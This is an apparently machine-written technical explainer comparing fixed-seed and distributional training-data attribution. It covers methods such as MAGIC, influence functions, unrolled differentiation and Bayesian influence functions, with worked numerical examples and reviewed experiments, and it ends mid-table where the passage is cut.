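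Five runs are also very few for estimating a Wasserstein distance. Removing one artwork should change the loss much less than changing the seed does, so the predicted shifts will rarely alter the order of the five losses. When the order stays the same, each loss is matched with its own shifted value, and the Wasserstein distance is the root-mean-square of the five per-run shifts.

Suppose the predicted shifts across five runs are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 for one image and 3, −3, 3, −3 and 0 for another. The first image has the higher mean influence, 2 against 0, but the second has the higher Wasserstein influence, 2.7 against 2. The second image's score may be that high only because there are so few runs. If the losses vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 100, and the shifts are unrelated to whether a run's loss is high or low, the upward and downward shifts almost cancel in the overall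 distribution. With thousands of runs and normally distributed shifts of the same typical size, the second image's Wasserstein influence would be about 0.04, while the first image's would still be 2.

An image can therefore get a high Wasserstein score from five runs just because the predictions for it are erratic. This may explain some of the differences between the ArtBench rankings. Retraining many times without a few of the top images from each ranking would show whether it does.

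A later study did retrain image generators after deleting data. In *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing generator, Stable Diffusion, to two ArtBench styles, ukiyo-e prints and post-impressionist paintings. They compared the effect of deleting all the training images in one style with that of deleting the same number at random, balanced between the styles. They measured the model's error in predicting the noise in held-out pictures.

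Compared with the random deletion, deleting a style raised the error on that style more than on the other, by 0.00127 for ukiyo-e and 0.00146 for post-impressionism. These are differences between average errors, so they measure a kind of mean influence for a very large group and don't measure the spread between runs.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues retrained repeatedly after deleting the images their attribution method ranked highest, and again after deleting random images. They report that targeted deletion moved the distribution of finished models further and more consistently than random deletion. This is evidence that the choice of deleted images affects the whole distribution of outcomes. But they show the distributions only in a plot, without distances or variances, and they used a single ranking. The study therefore can't show whether mean, variance and Wasserstein influence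 would have selected different images.

### Single examples and language models

No one has yet made this comparison for single examples in large models, or for language models of any size. The training runs needed to make it for a small language model already exist. In a leave-one-out experiment, *LoRIF* removed each of 50 text sequences in turn, trained with 50 seeds, and measured the loss on 487 test passages. Each of the 24,350 pairs of a removed sequence and a test passage therefore has 50 losses with the sequence in the data and 50 without it.

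That would be enough to rank the 50 sequences by all three measures for every passage, although the variance ranking would be as noisy as the one for the random tenths. *LoRIF* reports only results based on the average change in loss. Its training set has only 1,024 sequences, so the comparison might give different results for a language model trained on a normal amount of text.

Vary and colleagues have published the outputs of their retrained models, including those of the language model they trained further on Wikipedia text, with several seeds for each random subset of the data. Other researchers could use these outputs to repeat the ranking comparison for groups of examples without training anything, for instance by comparing the outputs for each subset with the pooled outputs for all the others.

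## Why not fix the random seed and study one model?

People who ask why a model made a mistake usually mean one particular model. Suppose a company has released a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf, and wants to know which training photographs are to blame. The company may not care what other training runs would have produced. If it kept the seed, it can repeat the run without one photograph and see what changes. With every random choice fixed, the same data always give the same model, so the classical formula works again and influence is a single number.

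Ilyas and Engstrom call this approach single-model attribution and argue that it makes perfect prediction possible. An attribution method gives one prediction for each dataset. If training is random, the average squared error of that prediction is the squared gap between the prediction and the mean outcome, plus the variance of the outcome between runs. No method can reduce that variance, so the best prediction is the mean. Fixing the random choices removes the variance.

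Training can be made fully repeatable. In *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2022), three runs with all seeds fixed had identical test accuracy at every recorded point and ended at 93.47 per cent.

### Differentiating through a training run

MAGIC, the method Ilyas and Engstrom built for this purpose, multiplies each training example's loss by a number that is normally 1. Setting that number to 0 removes the example. MAGIC holds the starting weights and the batches fixed, and estimates an example's influence by calculating how fast the measurement changes as the example's multiplier moves away from 1.

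A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows how the calculation works. The weight starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway towards a training number. The first batch contains the number 1 and the second contains 3. With multipliers $w_1$ and $w_2$, the two updates are

$$\theta_1 = 0.5\,w_1, \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 + 0.5\,w_2\,(3-\theta_1).$$

When both multipliers are 1, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 1.75. The measurement is the final weight, and MAGIC works backwards from it. In the second update, raising $w_2$ changes the final weight at a rate of 0.5 × (3 − 0.5) = 1.25, so the 3 has an influence of 1.25. The second update also halves any earlier change. Raising $w_1$ changes the weight at a rate of 0.5 in the first update, and half of that remains after the second, so the 1 has an influence of 0.25. Retraining confirms both influences, because the final weight drops by 1.25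 to 0.5 without the 3, and by 0.25 to 1.5 without the 1.

The influences of the two numbers add up to 1.5, which predicts a final weight of 0.25 when both are removed, but the weight stays at 0. Adding up separate influences also fails for duplicate photographs, and it makes MAGIC less accurate when researchers remove a larger share of the data.

A real network needs the same backward steps for millions of weights and hundreds or thousands of updates. MAGIC needs the weights from before every update, in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much memory. So it uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of the training.

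### Accuracy and cost

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers choose many random subsets of the training data, retrain without each one, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual measurements. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test of MAGIC on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds and added another language model.

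| Model | LDS, 1% of data removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier, CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.96 | – |
| Photograph classifier, CIFAR-10, mean of ten seeds (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues) | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2B, adapted to follow instructions (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.97 | – |
| Language model with 92 million weights, adapted to short stories (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues) | 0.995 | 0.996 |

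These scores are very high. In the experiments by Ilyas and Engstrom, the best older methods, TRAK and a form of influence functions, reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Part of that gap may arise because the test measures how well a method predicts the outcome of one fixed run, while TRAK is meant to predict an average over runs.

A single measurement with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Measuring influence on a thousand test photographs separately takes a thousand backward passes, whereas the computation for the older methods hardly grows with the number of test inputs. One pass is enough for a sum or average, such as the mean loss over a test set. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues use this to estimate influences on 500 separate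 photographs from 100 passes over different combinations of them, but the LDS falls from 0.91 to 0.45.

The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in a multiplier must produce a small change in the derivative. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training programs don't meet this condition and that finding a version that does can take work. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred updates and treat the result as the starting weights, but MAGIC then can't measure the effect of the data used in those updates. The company with the husky problem may therefore be unable to apply MAGIC to the classifier it released, only to one trained more smoothly.

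Long training runs cause another problem. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic, using 30,518 updates. As MAGIC worked backwards through the run, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per update. Growth of even 0.4 per cent multiplies the derivative by more than $10^{52}$ over the whole run, but 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about $10^{38}$, so almost 45 per cent of the scores came out infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the derivative fixed the overflow but not the predictions, which had an LDS of 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure is based on 12 removals, too few to distinguish these values from chance.

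MAGIC worked well when Lee and colleagues applied it to short stretches of training. For a larger model with 152 million weights, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 in four stretches of 100 updates each. But each score covers only the examples used in that stretch, not what the model learned earlier from the same kind of data.

### When every model changes and the distribution does not

Distributional influence misses changes to individual models that leave the overall distribution the same, as when every error in the concrete predictions changed sign. This can hide the cause of the company's problem. For example, suppose the measurement is 1 if a classifier recognises a certain husky and 0 if it doesn't. With a particular photograph in the training data, half of the runs give 0 and half give 1. If removing the photograph flips every result, every model has changed its answer, but the runs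 are still split evenly between 0 and 1.

This photograph has an influence of zero under every difference function. Fixed-seed attribution gives it an influence of −1 in half of the runs and +1 in the rest. If the released classifier outputs 0, fixed-seed attribution shows the company that the photograph caused the classifier's mistake, whereas the distributional result would have led it to look elsewhere.

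For someone about to train a new classifier with a new seed, though, the correct influence is zero, because the chance of recognising the husky is one half with or without the photograph.

Perfect predictions of an example's influence at many fixed seeds also give its distributional influence. Adding each predicted change to that run's measurement gives the distribution without the example, and averaging the changes gives the mean influence, which is zero here. But it is impossible to work out which runs changed from only the distributions with and without the example. Ilyas and Engstrom make the same point about averages and conclude that the single-model problem is harder.

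### Small changes that lead to different models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that current methods may be unable to predict how removing an example changes a single run with a fixed seed. Influence functions and unrolled differentiation estimate a small shift from the model's existing weights. If removing the example leads the run to a completely different solution, that estimate will be wrong.

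A tiny change to one weight can produce a substantially different model. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), the change was a single bit in one starting weight, the smallest change the computer can represent. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports multiplying one weight by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the data, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14 per cent of their answers, compared with 5.19 per cent for two networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the change mattered much less than a new seed.

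Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a network partway through training, altered one copy slightly and trained both with identical random choices. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies diverge. The loss rose along the straight line between their final weights, so the two networks had settled in different low-loss regions. The effect shrank quickly when the alteration was made later in training, and networks that started from already-trained weights were far more stable.

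These experiments change the weights rather than the data, but removing an example changes the weights too. The first batch that would have contained the example produces a slightly different update, which usually disturbs the weights much more than changing one bit does. This also happens when the example is given a multiplier of zero, as in MAGIC.

MAGIC's good results come mostly from settings where this kind of divergence is weak. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained for only 12 passes, or 600 updates, and the language models in the table started from trained weights. Step size also matters. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* tests a related method, which predicts the effect of removing an example from one update and follows that change to the end of the run. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the method's predictions and actual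 retraining was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.09 at 0.001. An exact derivative describes the effect of a tiny change in a multiplier, and in a sufficiently unstable run it poorly predicts the effect of setting the multiplier to zero.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also point out that deleting an example disturbs the order of the data. With batches of 32, deleting the tenth example moves the 33rd into the first batch, the 65th into the second, and so on. This is a good objection to deleting an example and reusing the seed, but it doesn't apply to setting the example's multiplier to zero, as MAGIC does. The company could therefore get two different classifiers from the original seed, one by deleting the photograph and the other by setting its multiplier to zero.

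### A test on data pruning

To compare the two approaches in practice, Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried to improve an image classifier by deleting harmful training images. They trained the classifier, a small Swin transformer, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images ten times, each with a different seed. Each run had 200,000 updates with batches of 64 images, or 256 passes through the data. They then used influence functions to predict how deleting each image would change each model's validation loss, which is measured on images kept out of training.

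For the fixed-seed approach, they listed, for each of the ten models, the 5,000 photographs whose removal was predicted to lower that model's loss the most. They then retrained each model with its original seed, leaving out the photographs on its list. For the distributional approach, they averaged the predictions over the ten models to make a single list of 5,000, then retrained all ten without those photographs, again with the original seeds.

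On average, both approaches improved test accuracy and validation loss compared with training on all the data, and the shared list improved both by more. The paper plots each model's results and the averages, but its text doesn't give the size of the gains or report a test of whether ten seeds are enough to establish the difference.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that if influence functions predicted individual models perfectly, a list made for one model should work at least as well for that model as a shared list. The shared list worked better, so they conclude that influence functions are more accurate as a distributional method. The first claim holds, at least for the validation loss that the lists were meant to reduce. But the result shows only that the predictions for individual models are imperfect, and averaging might help for a simpler reason.

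The shared list, chosen from the average scores of ten models, could beat a list chosen from one model's scores even if the seed made no difference to influence. Suppose that each photograph had exactly the same effect in every run, and that each model's score for it was this true effect plus independent random error, with the errors varying as much as the true effects do. One model's scores would then have a correlation of 0.71 with the true effects, and the average of ten would have a correlation of 0.95. If the effects and the errors both followed bell curves, the 5,000 photographs with the best average scores would bring about 35 per cent more benefit than the 5,000 chosen from one model's scores.

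Swapping lists between models would help distinguish the explanations. If a model improves as much with another model's list as with its own, the scores contain no useful information about that model, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues believe. If its own list works better, influence functions predict something about individual models, and the average did better because it contained less error.

Reusing the seed may not have reproduced the same training run, either. If the photographs were deleted rather than given a multiplier of zero, the remaining 45,000 would have formed different batches. Each retrained model would then have shared its starting weights with the original but not its data order, which makes the fixed-seed task harder than the one MAGIC attempts. The comparison did not include MAGIC, which would need only one backward pass per model because the validation loss is a single measurement.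 But these training runs were more than six times as long as the one in which Lee and colleagues saw it fail.

The experiment also gives no evidence for or against using variance or Wasserstein influence instead of mean influence, because the shared list ranks photographs by mean influence and the results are average accuracy and average loss. It supports averaging over seeds, which both sides accept, since Ilyas and Engstrom recommend averaging fixed-seed predictions over several seeds when the user cares about average behaviour.

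### The model that exists and the next one

The company can use fixed-seed attribution to answer its question about the classifier it has already released, as long as it can replay the training and the predictions are accurate. Distributional influence is better for choosing data for a future model, because nobody knows yet which of the possible training runs will produce that model.

A training example's influence with one fixed seed can be very different from its influence across seeds, even when the fixed-seed predictions are accurate. Lee and colleagues ranked the same blocks of training text by influence in short stretches of training with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. If the correlation between any two seeds were 0.09, a ranking from one seed would have a correlation of about 0.3 with the average over a very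 large number of seeds, and an average of ten would have about 0.7. A developer who deleted the blocks ranked most harmful in one run would have little reason to expect the next run to improve.

Results for whole kinds of data were much more consistent across runs. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were repeatedly over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training with three seeds, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random.

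A company may delete a few photographs and retrain with the old seed, hoping to repair one fault and otherwise keep the same classifier. If the deletion reshuffles the batches, or the run is long and unstable, the company will in effect get a new draw from the distribution of training outcomes.

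## How can the distribution without an example be predicted without retraining?

The direct way to measure distributional influence is to train many models without the example. Doing this for each of about a thousand concrete mixes, with 50 training runs per mix, would take about 50,000 runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead train one set of models on the full dataset and predict how leaving out a given mix would have changed each model.

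The recipe has three steps:

1. Train several models on all the data, each with its own seed, and record the measurement for each one.
2. For each model, use an attribution method to predict how much the measurement would change without the example. Add this per-run shift to the recorded measurement.
3. Apply the difference function to the two lists, the recorded measurements and the shifted ones.

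Suppose three runs predict strengths of 40, 42 and 47 MPa for a new mix, and the per-run shifts for removing one training mix are +1, 0 and −2. The predicted strengths without that mix are 41, 42 and 45 MPa. The mean influence is 0.33 MPa, the variance-increase influence is −5.8 MPa² and the Wasserstein influence is 1.3 MPa. To score another training mix, we keep the same three models and calculate new shifts.

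The shift for an individual run can be wrong without making the result wrong. The third step compares only the two lists, so the shifted list just has to look like a sample of new training runs.

### The influence-function formula

Influence functions calculate the shift from the finished model. The usual derivation assumes that training ends at a minimum of the average loss,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n(\theta),$$

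where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\ell_n$ is the loss on example $n$. To remove example $k$ gradually, we subtract a growing multiple of its loss and minimise $L(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the example has its full weight, and at $\varepsilon = 1/N$ it is gone.

Let $\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the minimum for a given $\varepsilon$. The slope at a minimum is zero, so

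$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) = \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta(\varepsilon)).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla \ell_k$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $L$. Full removal is a step of size $1/N$, so the weights change by about

$$\frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k(\theta^*).$$

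The gradient $\nabla \ell_k$ measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights, and the Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves around the minimum. The formula divides by the curvature because removing the same pull moves the minimum further when the loss curves less sharply.

Suppose a model with one weight $\theta$ is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on each number $x$ is $(\theta - x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, 3, and its second derivative is 2. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6. The predicted change from removing the 6 is therefore ⅓ × (−6/2) = −1, which gives a weight of 2.0. Retraining without the 6 would give the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

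The prediction falls short because it uses the rate of change when the 6 has full weight. As the 6 loses weight, the curvature falls and the rate steepens from −3 to −6.75. For the mean of $N$ numbers, the true change is $N/(N-1)$ times the predicted one. The true change is therefore 50 per cent larger than predicted with three numbers, but only 0.002 per cent larger with 50,000.

The last step is to convert a change in weights into a change in the measurement $m$. Multiplying by the gradient of $m$ gives the per-run shift,

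$$s = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_k(\theta^*).$$

Each training run ends at different weights, with different gradients and curvature, so removing the same example causes a different shift in each run.

### Inverting a very large Hessian

The Hessian of the concrete network, with its 34,000 weights, has more than a billion entries. Larger networks need an approximation, and a common one is EK-FAC, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues use for their image classifier. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that part of the Hessian would have a trillion entries, while the two tables have a million each.

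Neural networks also have directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss. The curvature there is zero, so the Hessian has no inverse. Rounding errors can also turn a curvature of zero into 0.000001, which becomes a million when inverted. The usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the curvature in curved directions and uses zero for flat ones. This requires a cut-off below which a direction counts as flat. With EK-FAC, Mlodozeniec and colleagues set it at one ten-thousandth of the largest curvature in each layer.

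EK-FAC can also get the size of the shifts badly wrong, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct this without retraining. They multiply the gradients of training examples by the true Hessian and then by the approximate inverse. A perfect inverse would return the original gradients. If the results are three times too long, dividing every shift by three fixes the scale. Multiplying a vector by the true Hessian doesn't require computing the full matrix and takes about as much compute as calculating a gradient.

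### Following the example through training

Training often stops before it reaches a minimum, and influence functions ignore the route it took. Unrolled differentiation follows the example's effect through every update. Let $u_t$ be the predicted change in the weights after $t$ updates if the example is missing, starting from $u_0 = 0$. For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights against the average gradient of each batch,

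$$u_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,u_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta_t).$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, $B$ is the batch size, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the example is in the batch and 0 otherwise. The first term carries forward the change from earlier updates, and the last term is the example's missing contribution to the current update.

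The curvature determines how each update affects an earlier change. With a step size of 0.1, each update preserves 80 per cent of the change in a direction with curvature 2, and all of it in a flat direction. Along a ridge with curvature −2, the change grows by 20 per cent per update. It also grows if the curvature is too high for the step size. At a curvature of 30, each update doubles the change and reverses its sign.

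After the last update, multiplying $u_T$ by the gradient of the measurement gives the per-run shift. The paper's recipe also divides by $N$ here, which looks like a slip because its update rule already gives the effect of removing the example completely. Dividing again would make the shift $N$ times too small.

This forward calculation needs only the current weights and the current $u_t$, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of training, and its running time is proportional to the number of updates. But every example needs its own $u_t$, which is as large as the network. For 50,000 photographs and a network with two million weights, that is 100 billion numbers. The backward calculation in MAGIC instead covers all the examples in one pass, but for only one measurement. The forward calculation takes no more computation for a group of examples than for a single one, because one $u_t$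 can represent the effect of any weighted combination of them. Chen and colleagues use this to get the effect of one such combination on every test input in a single pass.

Most optimisers also store information about past gradients, which changes when an example is removed. To compute each weight's step, AdamW, the usual choice for large models, divides a running average of the weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so removing an example changes both averages. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* removes the example from the gradient before AdamW processes it, then follows the change through the weights and both averages. Once the formula matches the optimiser, most of the remaining error comes from treating each update as linear. These errors accumulate, so scores are least accurate for examples that appear early in training.

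### Turning shifts into distributional influence

Write $X$ for a run's measurement and $s$ for its per-run shift, so that the predicted measurement without the example is $X + s$. Removing the example changes the mean by $\mathbb{E}[s]$, so mean influence is $-\mathbb{E}[s]$. The variance-increase influence is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X+s) - \mathrm{Var}(X) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,s) + \mathrm{Var}(s).$$

If runs with high measurements tend to move up and runs with low ones tend to move down, the covariance is positive and the variance rises because the runs spread apart.

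The Wasserstein distance lies between two simpler numbers:

$$|\mathbb{E}[s]| \;\le\; \mathcal{W}_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

The distance is at least the size of the change in the mean and at most the root-mean-square shift. It equals the root-mean-square shift if the shifts leave the runs in the same order.

Suppose four runs have outputs of 0, 0, 10 and 10. Each of the three sets of shifts below changes every output by 1 and leaves the mean at 5.

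| Per-run shifts | Predicted outputs | 2 Cov(X, s) | Var(s) | Change in variance | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, 11, 11 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 9, 9 | −10 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 | −1, 1, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Many attribution methods average their scores over several models to reduce noise. Adding that average to every run would shift the whole distribution by the same amount, so the predicted change in variance would always be zero. A user who wants to predict more than the mean therefore has to keep the shift for each run.

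For one example in a large dataset, almost all of the change in variance comes from the covariance. The shifts and the covariance shrink in proportion to $1/N$, while $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N^2$. The error in each shift is also of order $1/N^2$, as in the example of the mean, so $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is usually no bigger than the errors in the prediction.

### Why the two methods agree after long training

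Influence functions take much less computation than unrolled differentiation, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the two give nearly the same answer under certain conditions. For example, suppose training on the numbers 1, 2 and 6 starts with the weight at 3, uses all three numbers in every batch and has a step size of 0.25. In unrolled differentiation, each update halves the change predicted so far and adds −0.5 because the 6 no longer pulls the weight up. The predicted change is −0.5 after one update, then −0.75, then −0.875, and it approaches −1, which is the influence-function answer. The true change is −1.5, so both methods end up with the same error.

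In general, $u_t$ settles where updates remove as much as they add on average. A batch contains example $k$ with probability $B/N$, so each update adds $\eta_t \nabla \ell_k / N$ on average. The additions and removals balance when $H u = \nabla \ell_k / N$, and solving for $u$ gives the influence function.

In flat directions, however, the update doesn't shrink changes, so whatever $u_t$ picked up earlier in training remains. This is why, in the paper's Theorem 2, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function plus an unknown part in the flat directions. The theorem applies only to runs that end at a local minimum, and it relies on six assumptions.

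| Assumption | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| The example's gradient and the curvature of the average loss are bounded and vary smoothly | A small change in the weights then has a small effect on the next update |
| Step sizes shrink fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite, but their own sum is infinite | The noise from random batches dies out, but the run can still travel as far as it needs to |
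| The weights and the derivative stay bounded | The calculation would otherwise have no limit |
| At a minimum, the example's gradient has no part in the flat directions | Such a part would make the derivative grow for ever |
| Curvatures that aren't zero are not arbitrarily close to zero | Dividing by them stays safe |
| Near the minima, gradient descent with tiny steps converges quickly enough | The curvature settles down in time for the derivative to follow |

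These assumptions are much weaker than the classical requirement that the loss has a single minimum, but they still exclude some ordinary training. A constant step size violates the second assumption, and the overflow that Lee and colleagues encountered in a full training run suggests that the third can fail too.

The flat part often matters little. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. The pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) both multiply the input by 6, so moving from one to the other changes no prediction and doesn't affect a measurement based on predictions. But a direction can be flat for the training data and still change the answer to a new input, and then leaving out the flat part does matter. For linear models and their close relatives, such as logistic regression, Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the flat part is zero throughout training.

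They checked the theorem on the concrete data with a smaller network of about 4,800 weights, for which they could invert the exact Hessian. They calculated the changes each method predicted for 103 test mixes and tracked the correlation between the two sets of predictions during training. The correlation reached about 90 per cent late in training and was higher for smaller step sizes, as the theory predicts. Removing the flat part from the unrolled shifts made almost no difference.

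This is good evidence that influence functions can replace unrolled differentiation for this network. The agreement is encouraging because the training recipe used momentum, which the theorem leaves out. However, the test compares the two methods' predictions with each other, not with results from retraining. Correlation also ignores scale, so one method's predicted shifts could be twice as large as the other's.

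The two methods can give the same wrong answer. Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and two training examples with losses $(a-1)^2$ and $(b-5)^2$. Every run ends at $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, where both losses and both gradients are zero. Influence functions therefore predict that removing the second example changes nothing, and so does unrolled differentiation after long training. But without that example, nothing would move $b$ from its random starting value, so the variance of $b$ across runs would rise from zero to the variance of its starting value.

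The derivative is correct. With enough training, $b$ would still end at 5 even if the example's weight were cut by 99 per cent, and only removing the example completely would let $b$ take another value. Networks large enough to fit every training example perfectly could have the same problem. Weight decay, a penalty on large model weights, makes the problem less severe because it prevents a perfect fit.

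### Moving a whole distribution at once

Theorem 3 assumes that the finished weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of the weights $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta L(\theta)}$, and does not model the training steps. Weights with a lower loss $L$ are more likely, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how much more. At low temperature, when $\beta$ is very large, almost all runs end very close to a global minimum, where the loss is lowest.

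Reducing the weight of example $k$ changes the loss from $L$ to $L - \varepsilon\,\ell_k$, which slightly changes the Boltzmann distribution. We can approximate the new distribution by moving every set of model parameters in the old one by a small amount, $\theta \to \theta + \varepsilon\,r(\theta)$, where $r$ is any smooth, bounded function. By the theorem, for small enough $\varepsilon$, no choice of $r$ gives a better approximation than one that equals the influence function at every global minimum. The approximation error is the KL divergence divided by $\beta$, in the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

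At low temperature, this score is just the average amount by which the loss of the moved weights exceeds the new minimum. Starting from a global minimum, moving by $\varepsilon r$ adds

$$\varepsilon^2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,r^{\top} H r - \nabla \ell_k^{\top} r\right)$$

to the new loss, apart from much smaller terms. The expression is lowest when $H r = \nabla \ell_k$, which is the influence-function equation again. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6 it is $\varepsilon^2(r^2 + 6r)$, which is lowest at $r = -3$. Multiplying by $\varepsilon = 1/3$ gives the same change of −1 as before.

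The argument allows any number of minima, so it explains how influence functions could work for neural networks. How well it describes real training depends on whether the final weights follow a Boltzmann distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to Langevin dynamics, a form of SGD with extra random noise, which settles into such a distribution. For ordinary SGD, *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) proves that the long-run distribution resembles a Boltzmann distribution whose temperature is the step size. But its energy, which takes the place of the loss, also depends on the noise from random batches. The lowest-energy weights therefore don't always have the lowest loss, and a theorem about global minima of the loss may not describe the weights that SGD tends to reach.

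### Runs that would end in a different group

Local shifts can move each group of runs a little, but they can't change how many runs end up in each group.

Suppose 80 per cent of runs give an output of 0 and 20 per cent give 10. The average loss is the same in both groups, but the loss on one training example, $\ell_k$, is 0.2 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. Training on this example therefore made the second group less likely. If the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution with $\beta = N$, removing the example multiplies the probability of each set of weights, before normalization, by $e^{\ell_k}$, which is 1.22 for the first group and 3.32 for the second. After normalization, the shares become about 60 and 40 per cent, and the mean output rises from 2 to about 4. Influence functions would still predict outputs close to 0 for 80 per cent of the runs.

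Theorem 3 excludes this case by assuming that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum. The assumption holds if the network fits every training example perfectly, but then the example's gradient is zero and influence functions predict no change.

The shares can change even when the assumption holds. At low temperature, they depend on each valley's width as well as its depth, and removing an example may widen one valley more than another. The theorem doesn't rule out errors in the shares because it divides the KL divergence by $\beta$. If the predicted shares are 50 and 50 per cent and the true ones are 10 and 90, the KL divergence is about 0.5. Dividing that by a $\beta$ of a million gives practically zero, so the theorem can hold even when influence functions predict the wrong shares.

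Unrolled differentiation can detect a change in the share of runs in each group in principle, but rarely in practice. Suppose a run's starting weight decides which of two groups it ends up in, with a narrow border between them. Removing the example moves the border slightly. Most runs start far from the border and have derivatives close to zero, while the few that start on it have enormous ones. With infinitely many runs, the predicted average shift would be right. But if one run in 500 starts on the border, a sample of 50 runs will miss it 90 per cent of the time. If the sample does include such a run, the method predicts that it will land far outside both groups, when in reality several runs would have switched groups.

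Results can fall into separate groups in real training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes tasks on which some seeds succeed and others fail, with few results in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), about 40 per cent of the runs on the hardest task scored near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80. This split isn't certain, because there were only ten seeds and a test for more than one peak gave p = 0.07. In a separate experiment on the same task, the choice of training data accounted for 48 per cent of the variance in the results. This is consistent with the data affecting which group a run falls into, but the experiment used only three draws of data.

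### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the Hessian and the local shift. It starts from a Bayesian posterior that gives a set of weights probability proportional to $e^{-\sum_n \ell_n(\theta)}$ times a prior. Apart from the prior, this is the Boltzmann distribution with $\beta = N$.

Reducing the weight of example $k$ by a small amount $\delta$ multiplies the probability of each set of weights by about $1 + \delta(\ell_k - \mathbb{E}[\ell_k])$, so weights with a high loss on the example become more likely. For a measurement $\phi$, the new average is

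$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\,(1 + \delta(\ell_k - \mathbb{E}[\ell_k]))\big] = \mathbb{E}[\phi] + \delta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_k, \phi).$$

The Bayesian influence function is the effect of increasing the example's weight, so it has the opposite sign:

$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_k, \phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_k, \phi).$$

It approximates mean influence under the posterior, and Kreer and colleagues describe it as a special case of distributional attribution. The same reasoning gives a version for the variance. Since $\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}[\phi^2] - \mathbb{E}[\phi]^2$, its rate of change as the example's weight increases is

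$$-\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_k, \phi^2) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_k, \phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_k, (\phi - \mathbb{E}[\phi])^2\big).$$

Variance-increase influence subtracts in the other order, so it is approximately the same covariance without the minus sign.

These formulas can capture changes in the share of runs that produce each output. In the case with outputs of 0 and 10, the training example's loss has a covariance of 1.6 with the output and 9.6 with the output's squared distance from the mean.

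| | With the example | Without it, predicted | Without it, true |
|---|---|---|---|
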